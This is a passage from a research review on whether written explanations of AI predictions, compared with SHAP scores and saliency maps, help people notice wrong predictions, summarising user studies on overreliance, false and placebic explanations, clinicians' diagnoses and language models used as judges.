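Participants saw only the 93 activities for which all four explanations had passed the accuracy check. Das and colleagues chose only these activities so that they could compare the styles of explanation without differences in accuracy. The table shows that users liked LIME+ as much as SHAP, but we can't tell from this whether they care about accuracy or would have noticed LIME+'s errors.

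The standard for accuracy was also weak. An explanation counted as accurate if at least one sensor it named was near where the activity normally happens. If the model recognized sleep from a kitchen thermostat, a faithful explanation would have counted as inaccurate.

In the study's best-known result, participants preferred explanations to a bare label, such as "The activity is 'bathing'", by 84.3% to 15.7%. The 144 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose among five texts for each activity, four of them explanations, so random choices would have given explanations 80%. Each explanation got about 21% of the choices on average, compared with 15.7% for the label, so the preference for explanations was real but modest.

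Das and colleagues think users preferred LIME+ to LIME because of the added durations, since they consider the sensors in the two explanations to be the same. But in one of their published examples, which explains why the model predicted that someone was cooking, LIME named only thermostats, while LIME+ also named the pantry door. The two methods also had different accuracy rates, so they can't always have named the same sensors. Users may have preferred LIME+ partly because it gave more sensible reasons.

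Participants did react to odd reasons. They were less likely to agree that the system had identified the activity correctly after reading LIME or LIME+ explanations than after reading SHAP explanations or even seeing only the label. In one example, the system identified cooking based on thermostats near the kitchen and the bathroom. Das and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to poor wording, but LIME's sentences came from the same template as SHAP's, so the choice of sensors seems a more likely cause.

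The system had identified every activity correctly. Participants recognized that a bathroom thermostat is a strange reason to think someone is cooking, but they wrongly concluded that the answer was probably false. They were judging whether the reason was plausible, and had no way to tell whether the model had used it.

### Explanations with no information

A placebic explanation, which gives no relevant information, might read, "We refused the loan because your application did not meet our conditions for approval." This is true, but the applicant already knew it from the refusal.

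The idea comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarizes the paper as finding that people accepted uninformative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people examine the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments comparing placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information people can use in later cases. The researchers wrote both kinds themselves, and both were in words, so the experiments don't compare words with charts.

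The first experiment, which Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) describe in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics. Online workers solved practice puzzles, and an AI assistant recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group got no explanation of the recommended move. Another got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved test puzzles without help. A puzzle's score was

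$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

so people scored higher by solving it faster and with fewer mistakes. Someone who needed two moves and 30 seconds would score 0.129, which was the average for the actionable group.

In the second experiment, 189 people chose the age at which someone should start claiming a US Social Security pension to get the most money over their lifetime. One placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation for the same case was that the person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

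| Result on the test | Actionable | Placebic | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: average score (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Pension: average error in years (lower is better) | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better on the test after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The advantage over no explanation was less certain. It was significant for the bonuses that participants earned by choosing good pension ages, but not for the chess scores or the pension errors.

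Users gave similar ratings with either kind of explanation. In the chess experiment, neither satisfaction nor the perceived value of the explanations differed significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that the groups were equally satisfied, because only 96 people answered the survey and the researchers did not test for equivalence. In the pension experiment, an equivalence test showed that satisfaction with the assistant was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

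However, only one of the three statements behind that satisfaction score mentioned the assistant's explanations. The other two were about enjoying the assistant or working with it. Participants also rated separate statements about whether the explanations had helped. The actionable group gave slightly higher ratings, but the data were too imprecise to show whether the groups differed. Participants may have partly noticed which explanations were useful, but a question about enjoyment would not have shown this.

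Shymanski and colleagues also found that people who made smaller errors on the pension test rated the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating). Participants saw the right answer after every choice, so they may have judged the explanations by how well they were doing. An applicant who gets a loan refusal letter has no such results to judge its explanation by.

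Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanation in either experiment, although the researchers had expected any text at all to please people. Because the placebic texts were true, the experiments test whether people notice that an explanation is empty, which may be easier or harder than noticing that it is false.

### False explanations, alone and side by side

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) did include false explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters getting headline suggestions from AI assistants. Participants read 11 responses to the same article, most of them written by GPT-3.5. Some gave the model's reasons for its headline, some gave no reasons, and two gave a deliberately false account of how the model had chosen it.

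Participants first rated each response by itself, saying how much they agreed that it made sense, that it was useful and that they trusted the assistant. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the kinds of response (for trust, *p* = 0.60). People trusted an assistant that gave false reasons about as much as one that gave apparently genuine ones. Most participants agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5.

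The same people then ranked some of the responses side by side by trustworthiness. This time they ranked the false explanations below the genuine ones, but still above a response that gave no reasons and only claimed to result from deep thought. Several participants said this claim made them trust a response less.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people usually see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are probably closer to everyday use. Paraschou and colleagues likewise found a clear preference only when participants saw both formats.

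But seeing responses side by side may not have helped people recognize false explanations. Participants had no information about how the model actually chose its headlines, so they could only judge which explanation sounded better. GPT-3.5 also wrote a new headline for each response, and people may have ranked some responses lower because of their headlines. The task also changed, since ranking forces people to put one response above another even if the difference seems slight.

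Sharma and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. They therefore compared explanations that were false by design with explanations of unknown accuracy.

### Arguments for wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer look right. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a short argument for and another against the right answer, and do the same for one wrong answer. People then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

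| What people read with the answer | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | General: right answer | General: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for it | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt that it is obvious. Together, the two effects reduced the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers from almost two points to about one.

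Showing both arguments prevented most of the rise in confidence in wrong answers, but it also made people less confident in right ones. On the social questions, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was no larger with both arguments than with supporting arguments alone. Adding a counterargument to every explanation may therefore not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

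These shifts aren't all mistakes. Most of the wrong answers were unlikely but possible, and an argument can remind people of circumstances in which such an answer would be true. Even with an argument in their favour, the average rating for wrong answers stayed below 3 ("plausible"). The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants may account for some of the change.

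The researchers told GPT-4o which answer to argue for and which side to take, so it was not explaining its own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless cite this research as evidence that people find a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its prediction is wrong. The result does show how persuasive such text can be, and a model defending its own mistake might well write something similar.

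In a study of over 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that participants trusted wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations nearly as much as correct answers with honest ones. Older and highly educated participants were more sceptical.

### Why errors might go unnoticed

One proposed cause is that readers mistake ease of reading for evidence that an explanation is correct. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people confused confident wording with correctness. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in an opinion paper that coherent, accessible language makes self-explanations seem more plausible, but they did not test the idea.

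The experiments in this section also don't test whether fluency makes errors more believable. Das and colleagues used the same template for SHAP and LIME, and language models wrote both the true and the false explanations in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Researchers could isolate the effect of fluency by writing easy-to-read and hard-to-read versions of a narrative with a known error, keeping the claims identical. If more people believed the error in the easy version, fluency would be part of the cause. Until someone does this for explanations of AI predictions, the effect of fluency remains a reasonable guess.

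A simpler cause is that users can't check the explanation against the model. The loan applicant knows how much she owes, so she would probably notice if the letter gave the wrong amount. But she can't tell whether her debt lowered the score by 0.08 or raised it, because only the lender has the model. She couldn't find that error by reading carefully, however the letter was written.

Users clearly lack this information, but these experiments don't show how many more errors they would catch with it. The few data scientists who questioned the assumptions in Martens and colleagues' stories did have the SHAP values, but their training may have helped them as much as the values did. A proper test would therefore give the values to only half of a group of laypeople.

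### When users do notice

People seem to notice errors best when an explanation conflicts with something they can see or already know. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless heatmaps over images led to different levels of confidence from meaningful ones. Anyone can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, but a layperson has much less to compare with a sentence about a credit model.

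Knowledge of the subject should help for the same reason, as it does for the doctor in Herrewijnen and colleagues' example, although text that merely sounds correct can mislead clinicians too. But checking an explanation against what one already knows catches only implausible explanations. If a model has learned to count a clean repayment record against loan applicants, an expert may reject the accurate explanation and accept a false one that fits what she knows about lending.

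The accuracy of an explanation may also affect what users do without changing how much trust they report. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with truthful and random explanations of a classifier's output. When the classifier was highly accurate, users reported the same trust with both kinds of explanation, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. When the classifier was bad, users reported little trust whichever explanation they saw, presumably because they could see its mistakes.

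## Do explanations in words help users notice a wrong prediction?

An explanation can help a loan officer even if she doesn't know whether it is faithful, as long as it makes her doubt the model's wrong predictions and trust its right ones. Researchers test this by showing people a mix of right and wrong predictions and counting how often they follow each kind.

In a task with two possible answers, these counts determine how well people decide:

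$$A = p\,R_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,(1-R_{\text{wrong}})$$

*A* is the share of decisions that are correct, and *p* is the share of predictions that are right. *R*<sub>right</sub> is the share of right predictions that people follow. *R*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of wrong predictions that they follow, which is their overreliance.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and an explanation leads people to follow three more of every 100 right predictions and seven more of every 100 wrong ones. They gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on the right predictions and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on the wrong ones. Overreliance has grown, but overall accuracy hasn't changed.

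### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

The most direct comparison of text and attributions on this point comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays, each shown with some background on the patient and one finding suggested by an AI model, such as pneumonia. Participants judged whether the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

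The participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with an explanation in words and 20 with both. Three experienced radiologists had judged beforehand which suggestions were right, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

Participants believed that they were using four different AI models, but a single image classifier made all the suggestions. The texts came from a language component that shared the classifier's image analysis and had learned from explanations in real radiology reports, so the texts were closer to self-explanations than to narratives written from attribution scores. Grad-CAM produced the maps.

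After the last case, participants ranked the four versions.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Text had the best average rank, but slightly more people ranked the combination first. The map alone did a little worse than no explanation. Participants also thought the model with the maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with the texts, although the two were equally accurate.

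Their diagnoses did not reflect these preferences. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the combination. In a set of 100 X-rays with 30 wrong suggestions, that would mean about two more errors with text.

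Text had the opposite effect when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Participants were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with the combination. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions. Text seems to have made them somewhat more willing to agree, whether or not the AI was right.

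Kayser and colleagues call the overreliance "severe", which seems too strong for a difference of six or seven points. They also made many comparisons, and some effects were no longer significant after they adjusted for this. The result they single out as still significant is a benefit of combining text and maps, which concerns different cases. The two differences for wrong suggestions were significant only at the 5% level before the adjustment, so they are better treated as suggestive.

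Participants took an average of 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 39.6 with a map and 36.0 with no explanation, so rushing doesn't seem to explain the extra agreement.

The texts could also describe a finding's size and severity, how certain it was and what else it might be, none of which a map shows. Like most of the preference studies, the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of words from the effect of content.

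### When a good explanation supports bad advice

Kayser and colleagues also had the three radiologists rate the factual correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation can be largely correct even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, a text might accurately describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. They split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations of right or wrong suggestions with higher- or lower-rated explanations, and illustrate each combination with a case.

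| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion wrong** | *Revealing:* the AI suggests atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The poor explanations help clinicians spot the mistake. | *Misleading:* the AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). The good explanations lead clinicians to agree. |
| **Suggestion right** | *Confusing:* the AI correctly suggests aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs). The poor explanations make clinicians less accurate than no explanation would. | *Convincing:* the AI correctly suggests pneumonia. Clinicians are very accurate, especially with text. |

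In the misleading cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong suggestion with a text explanation than with no explanation. More factually correct explanations are therefore not always better, because accurate details can make a wrong diagnosis more believable.

The combination of text and map did best where the two kinds of correctness matched, in the revealing and convincing cases. Participants were 7.1 percentage points more accurate with it than with text alone, 4.5 points more than with a map alone and 6.3 points more than with no explanation. Accuracy in these cases was 76.5% with text alone and about 84% with the combination. This is the benefit that remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

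A clinician at work can't tell which cases match, because she doesn't know whether the suggestion is right. When the two kinds of correctness did not match, explanations tended to reduce accuracy, by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop narrowly missed significance. Across all cases, the combination had no significant advantage.

It might do better in a hospital than in the experiment. Wrong suggestions usually come with poor explanations, but the researchers chose cases spread evenly across the whole range of ratings, so mismatches may have been more common in the study than in practice.

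When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated the map as more useful the less correct the map was. Neither texts nor the combination showed this pattern. This suggests that a map can help by highlighting an irrelevant part of the chest, which warns users that the suggestion may be wrong.

Participants rated explanations as more useful in cases that they went on to judge correctly, and this link was about equally strong for all types of explanation. But they consistently rated texts as the most useful type, even though texts did not make participants more accurate overall.

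### Text compared with no explanation

Other experiments leave out attributions and test whether a prediction with a written explanation is better than a prediction alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), 320 people recruited through Prolific read a table of facts about a person. Half judged whether the person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case. One group saw only this prediction, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

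GPT-4o wrote these texts about its own predictions without any attribution scores, so they were self-explanations, though Marusich and colleagues call them narratives. The words appeared on screen one after another to discourage participants from skipping them.

None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. They did affect how often people followed the AI, but only the neutral texts increased this significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive texts, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. Developers therefore won't necessarily prevent overreliance by asking for plain, neutral explanations.

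In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more, which may explain why the additional reliance did not improve decisions. Because GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and prompt, an equal rise in both kinds of reliance should have improved accuracy slightly. Either reliance on wrong predictions rose more, or the improvement was too small for the experiment to detect.

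Fewer participants outperformed the AI when its explanation was persuasive. The share who were more accurate than the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone, 31.2% with a neutral explanation, 22.5% with a somewhat persuasive one and 23.8% with an extremely persuasive one. These differences were not significant, so they are only weak evidence that persuasive text discourages people from using their own judgment.

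Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. This should have helped them judge how far to trust GPT-4o, but their reliance on it still rose. Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and they never find out whether most of the people they refuse would have repaid.

These texts did not help people decide in the experiment. No group saw feature attributions, so we can't conclude that a SHAP chart would have been any better.

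Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on reliance with factual questions. They gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from an invented language model called Theta. The answers, some right and some wrong, came with supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than details did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

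Participants did rely less on a wrong answer when its supporting details contradicted each other than when the details were consistent or there were none. Similarly, Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT and found that they took contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

Readers can therefore notice an error if the explanation has a fault they can see without knowing the right answer. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers did not add these contradictions themselves, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the result. Such contradictions may also become rarer as language models improve, which would leave readers with fewer clues.

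Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean an argument for the answer, and they don't claim that it describes how the model reached that answer. This limits what the experiment can show about explanations of a credit model. The experiment is still relevant to self-explanations, because users who ask a chatbot for its reasons often get this kind of text.

Text explanations may also lead people to misjudge a model's overall reliability. Marusich and colleagues cite *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. That study compared people's confidence in the answers with the model's own confidence. The finding fits the clinicians' belief that the model with the texts was more accurate than the identical model with the maps.

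### Attributions cause overreliance too

Attributions can also lead people to accept wrong predictions, so these results don't by themselves count against explanations in words. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) report in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations could make people accept an AI's predictions more often, whether or not the explanations were correct. Bansal and colleagues used saliency maps in one task and explanations written by experts in another, so the problem is not specific to prose.

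Pafla and colleagues tested both forms. They had 136 people read short passages and judge whether an AI's answers to questions about the passages were correct. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing this ratio.

In one example, the AI was asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the title as Khagan, but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The saliency map highlighted "posthumously declared", which comes just before the AI's answer in the passage. A reader who looked only at those words would see apparent support for the wrong answer.

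Some participants saw an attribution map made with integrated gradients or conservative LRP. Others saw the passage with words that people had highlighted, or with only the AI's answer marked. The text groups read an explanation by another person or by ChatGPT, or an extract from the passage. People had written some of the answers and explanations, but participants were told that everything came from an AI.

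| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **First set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 79% |
| Map from integrated gradients | 81% |
| Map from conservative LRP | 73% |
| Words highlighted by people | 72% |
| AI's answer marked in the passage | 72% |
| **Second set of questions** | |
| No explanation | 73% |
| Explanation written by a person | 77% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT | 68% |
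| Extract from the passage | 68% |

Maps and texts came with different questions, so the percentages are comparable only within each set. One map and one text did slightly better than no explanation, and the others did worse, but none of the differences within a set was significant, and each group had only about 15 people. There is no evidence in this experiment that maps protect people from errors better than text does.

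Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, even though they had the passage in front of them and could have checked.

In the study's best-known result, participants who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.38). Those who were more satisfied with the explanations (−0.25) or found them more helpful (−0.26) also performed worse. Pafla and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because an explanation that people find good can make them accept a wrong answer.

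The study's design explains at least part of this correlation. Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so people differed mainly in how many wrong ones they accepted. The researchers point out that distrust was the correct attitude, since the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might well have done best.

The correlation could also exist because noticing errors lowered trust, rather than because trust stopped people from noticing them. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, and someone who had just caught four mistakes had good reason to distrust the AI.

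Maps from integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them made the most correct judgements. They also took significantly longer than people who saw words highlighted by a person. Pafla and colleagues speculate that an unconvincing map made them check the passage more carefully. If so, their accuracy would be a poor reason to recommend the maps. The difference in accuracy may also be due to chance.

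Participants trusted ChatGPT's fluent explanations significantly less than extracts from the passage. Pafla and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's wordiness may have put people off. Extracts are also easy to check, since the reader only has to find the sentence. However, people who saw extracts were no better at judging the answers than people who read ChatGPT's explanations.

Some attributions help people find errors. Truss and colleagues cite experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps improved experts' performance at inspecting products and reading medical images. In the circuit-board study mentioned earlier, inspectors with heatmaps detected 93.0% of defects, compared with 82.0% without them, and did not work more slowly. They could look at the highlighted component to see whether it was damaged, so this benefit may not extend to SHAP scores for tabular data.

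Studies of explanations in general have had less encouraging results. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-review that searched hundreds of papers for experiments with suitable controls and found only nine. In these, adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not significantly improve people's performance at classification. The texts tested by Marusich and colleagues didn't help either, so their result is typical of explanations in general rather than specific to those in words.

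### Radiologists who did better with text

The strongest evidence that text can improve decisions is a 2026 randomized experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

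A control group worked without AI. The other groups got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against them, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
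|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the short answer (plausible range 0.3 to 14.2). The second figure better measures what the reasoning added, because the first also includes the benefit of having GPT-4's diagnosis. But the short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief justification, so the comparison was between less and more text.

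Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 rather than the radiologists. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis in 20 right with the step-by-step prompt than with the short answer. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so this case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage over the short answer when they controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this second test leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. In another analysis that controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points, just short of significance (*p* = 0.081).

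They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often with the short answer. Compared with the short answer, the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at noticing errors, but it didn't make them worse either, unlike the texts in most of the other experiments.

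The rates for wrong diagnoses are also based on very few patients. GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 when it gave step-by-step reasoning and five when it gave the short answer. Since it was wrong about different patients in each format, some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

The list of diagnoses shows how much the effect of text depends on its content. The list was longer than the step-by-step reasoning and gave doctors alternatives to consider, as they would in ordinary practice. Yet when its first suggestion was wrong, doctors still followed it in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

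The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, even though their accuracy was almost ten points higher with the best format than with the worst. Neither this experiment nor the one with chest X-rays found that doctors preferred the format with which they diagnosed best.

The two experiments are hard to compare directly. Spitzer and colleagues tested experienced specialists and had no group with saliency maps, while Kayser and colleagues tested students and non-specialists, who probably had less knowledge to check an explanation against. Kayser and colleagues' texts were also much shorter and came from a weaker model.

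## What should be measured besides preference, and how should explanations be presented?

In several of the experiments that included wrong predictions, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how well they made decisions with it. Researchers therefore need to test understanding and decisions directly, which takes time and many paid participants. Some have tried to reduce both by using language models in place of people.

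### Language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether narratives help LLM judges with several tasks. A conventional model predicted the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now older models, wrote narratives from the SHAP scores for 60 of these predictions. The same two models then served as the judges, making 2,730 judgments. In an earlier study by the same group, their narratives had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality.

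Four of the comparisons tested whether adding a narrative to the SHAP scores made judges more accurate. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the narrative, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative | Odds ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47–1.48) |
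| The same task in a second test | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68–2.28) |
| Say how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79–2.37) |
| Say how large the error is after studying five other weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75–4.61) |

None of these differences was significant, but that doesn't show the narratives were useless. Lukassen and colleagues treat an odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect, and every range in the table extends well beyond those limits. Three of the four estimates favour the narratives.

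Judging the error may also have been too hard for any benefit to show. The judges had to choose one of four bands, and the error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks. Always choosing that band would have been correct 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were in either of the first two rows. A narrative about the inputs and scores won't help people judge how wrong a forecast is if the inputs and scores don't contain that information.

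The second test included a placebo, a narrative about a different week. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%. The judges' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence whatever its content, but the rise with the placebo narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). In the first test, confidence was not significantly higher with the narrative than with just the data it restated (3.92 versus 3.81, *p* = 0.62).

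The clearest result came from a fifth task, in which the judges had to say whether a forecast was reliable. For half of the forecasts, the researchers had altered the household's past electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. The narratives described the resulting SHAP scores as if nothing were wrong.

| Inputs | Called unreliable without narrative | Called unreliable with narrative |
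|---|---|---|
| Altered | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Unaltered | 5.0% | 1.7% |

The judges detected half as many of the altered cases when they were given a narrative. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the text made strange inputs seem reasonable. The figures also fit a simpler account, that a narrative made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable. The odds ratios imply that the odds of judging a forecast reliable roughly tripled for both altered and unaltered inputs, although the change for unaltered inputs was not significant. Under either account, people can miss a problem with the data because of a narrative that reports its scores correctly. The researchers recommend putting a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

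It is unclear how far these results apply to people, because no people took part in the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues. A language model can read a table of SHAP scores without help, so a narrative that restates the table adds little. The loan survey by Martens and colleagues showed that many laypeople can't, so a narrative may help them more. But fluent text may also sway them more easily, which is why Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with human readers.

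### Language models as raters

Language models may be better at predicting which explanations people will like. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how well the explanation supports the next decision ("actionability"). They also asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about one telephone customer. For the four of these explanations that had no plot, the average human and LLM ratings on the eight qualities had a rank correlation of 0.69 (32 pairs of ratings).

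Part of this agreement may come from scoring some qualities higher than others, whatever the explanation. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to give high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, their ratings will correlate even when they disagree about which explanation is clearest. Someone choosing between explanations needs agreement within each quality. Within qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. But with only four explanations, even a perfect match would occur by chance about one time in 24.

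GPT-5.4 rated text with a plot higher than text alone on all eight qualities. The text was a list of features and numbers, so this result is little evidence about narratives. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report how well the model's ratings agreed with human ratings only for explanations without plots, so we don't know whether people also prefer text with a plot.

The ratings of faithfulness are the hardest to trust. GPT-5.4 saw the explanations but had no access to the model's workings. Its ratings hardly correlated (−0.13) with the usual test of deleting the important features. They correlated strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable an explanation was when the input changed slightly. The researchers point out that this may be partly because SHAP was both rated higher and more stable than LIME. GPT-5.4 also saw the name of the method, so it could have been rating the methods' reputations.

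Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4's ratings of how understandable an explanation was overall correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's. Claude's and Mistral's ratings were practically uncorrelated (−0.02). GPT-5.4 also gave lower ratings when prompted to act as an end user with no technical background, but the comparison with people averaged over all the roles, so it didn't test whether GPT-5.4 imitated a layperson accurately.

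Other comparisons support a limited role for LLM judges. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), language models answered questions from an earlier user study about how helpful explanations were and what the system would predict. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, the models agreed well with people on broad qualities but were worse at checking numbers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to 14 models and five user studies, and reports that agreement with people varies by model and task. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compares 14 language models with 216 people at an earlier stage of research, when developers choose which of many possible explanations to test on users. That seems a sensible use, since a poor choice at this stage does little harm and people still do the final evaluation.

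### Ratings and choices can disagree

Even how much people like an explanation is harder to measure than it seems. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of verbal explanations and asked about them in two ways in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. One set came from models that used the five most informative features, and the other from models restricted to informative features that people had also rated as easy to understand. For example, to predict whether someone smokes, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements.

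Fifty-nine people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The familiar features scored higher by 1.03 points for telephone customers and 0.08 points for smokers, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better. They chose the familiar features 185 times out of 300 for telephone customers and 200 times out of 300 for smokers, both significantly more than half.

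Rossberg and colleagues consider a direct choice between two explanations more sensitive than ratings. Some people tended to give higher ratings than others, which accounted for 55% of the remaining variation in ratings for telephone customers and 80% for smokers. Direct choice avoids this problem, although it can magnify slight differences. Neither method measured whether people understood the familiar features better.

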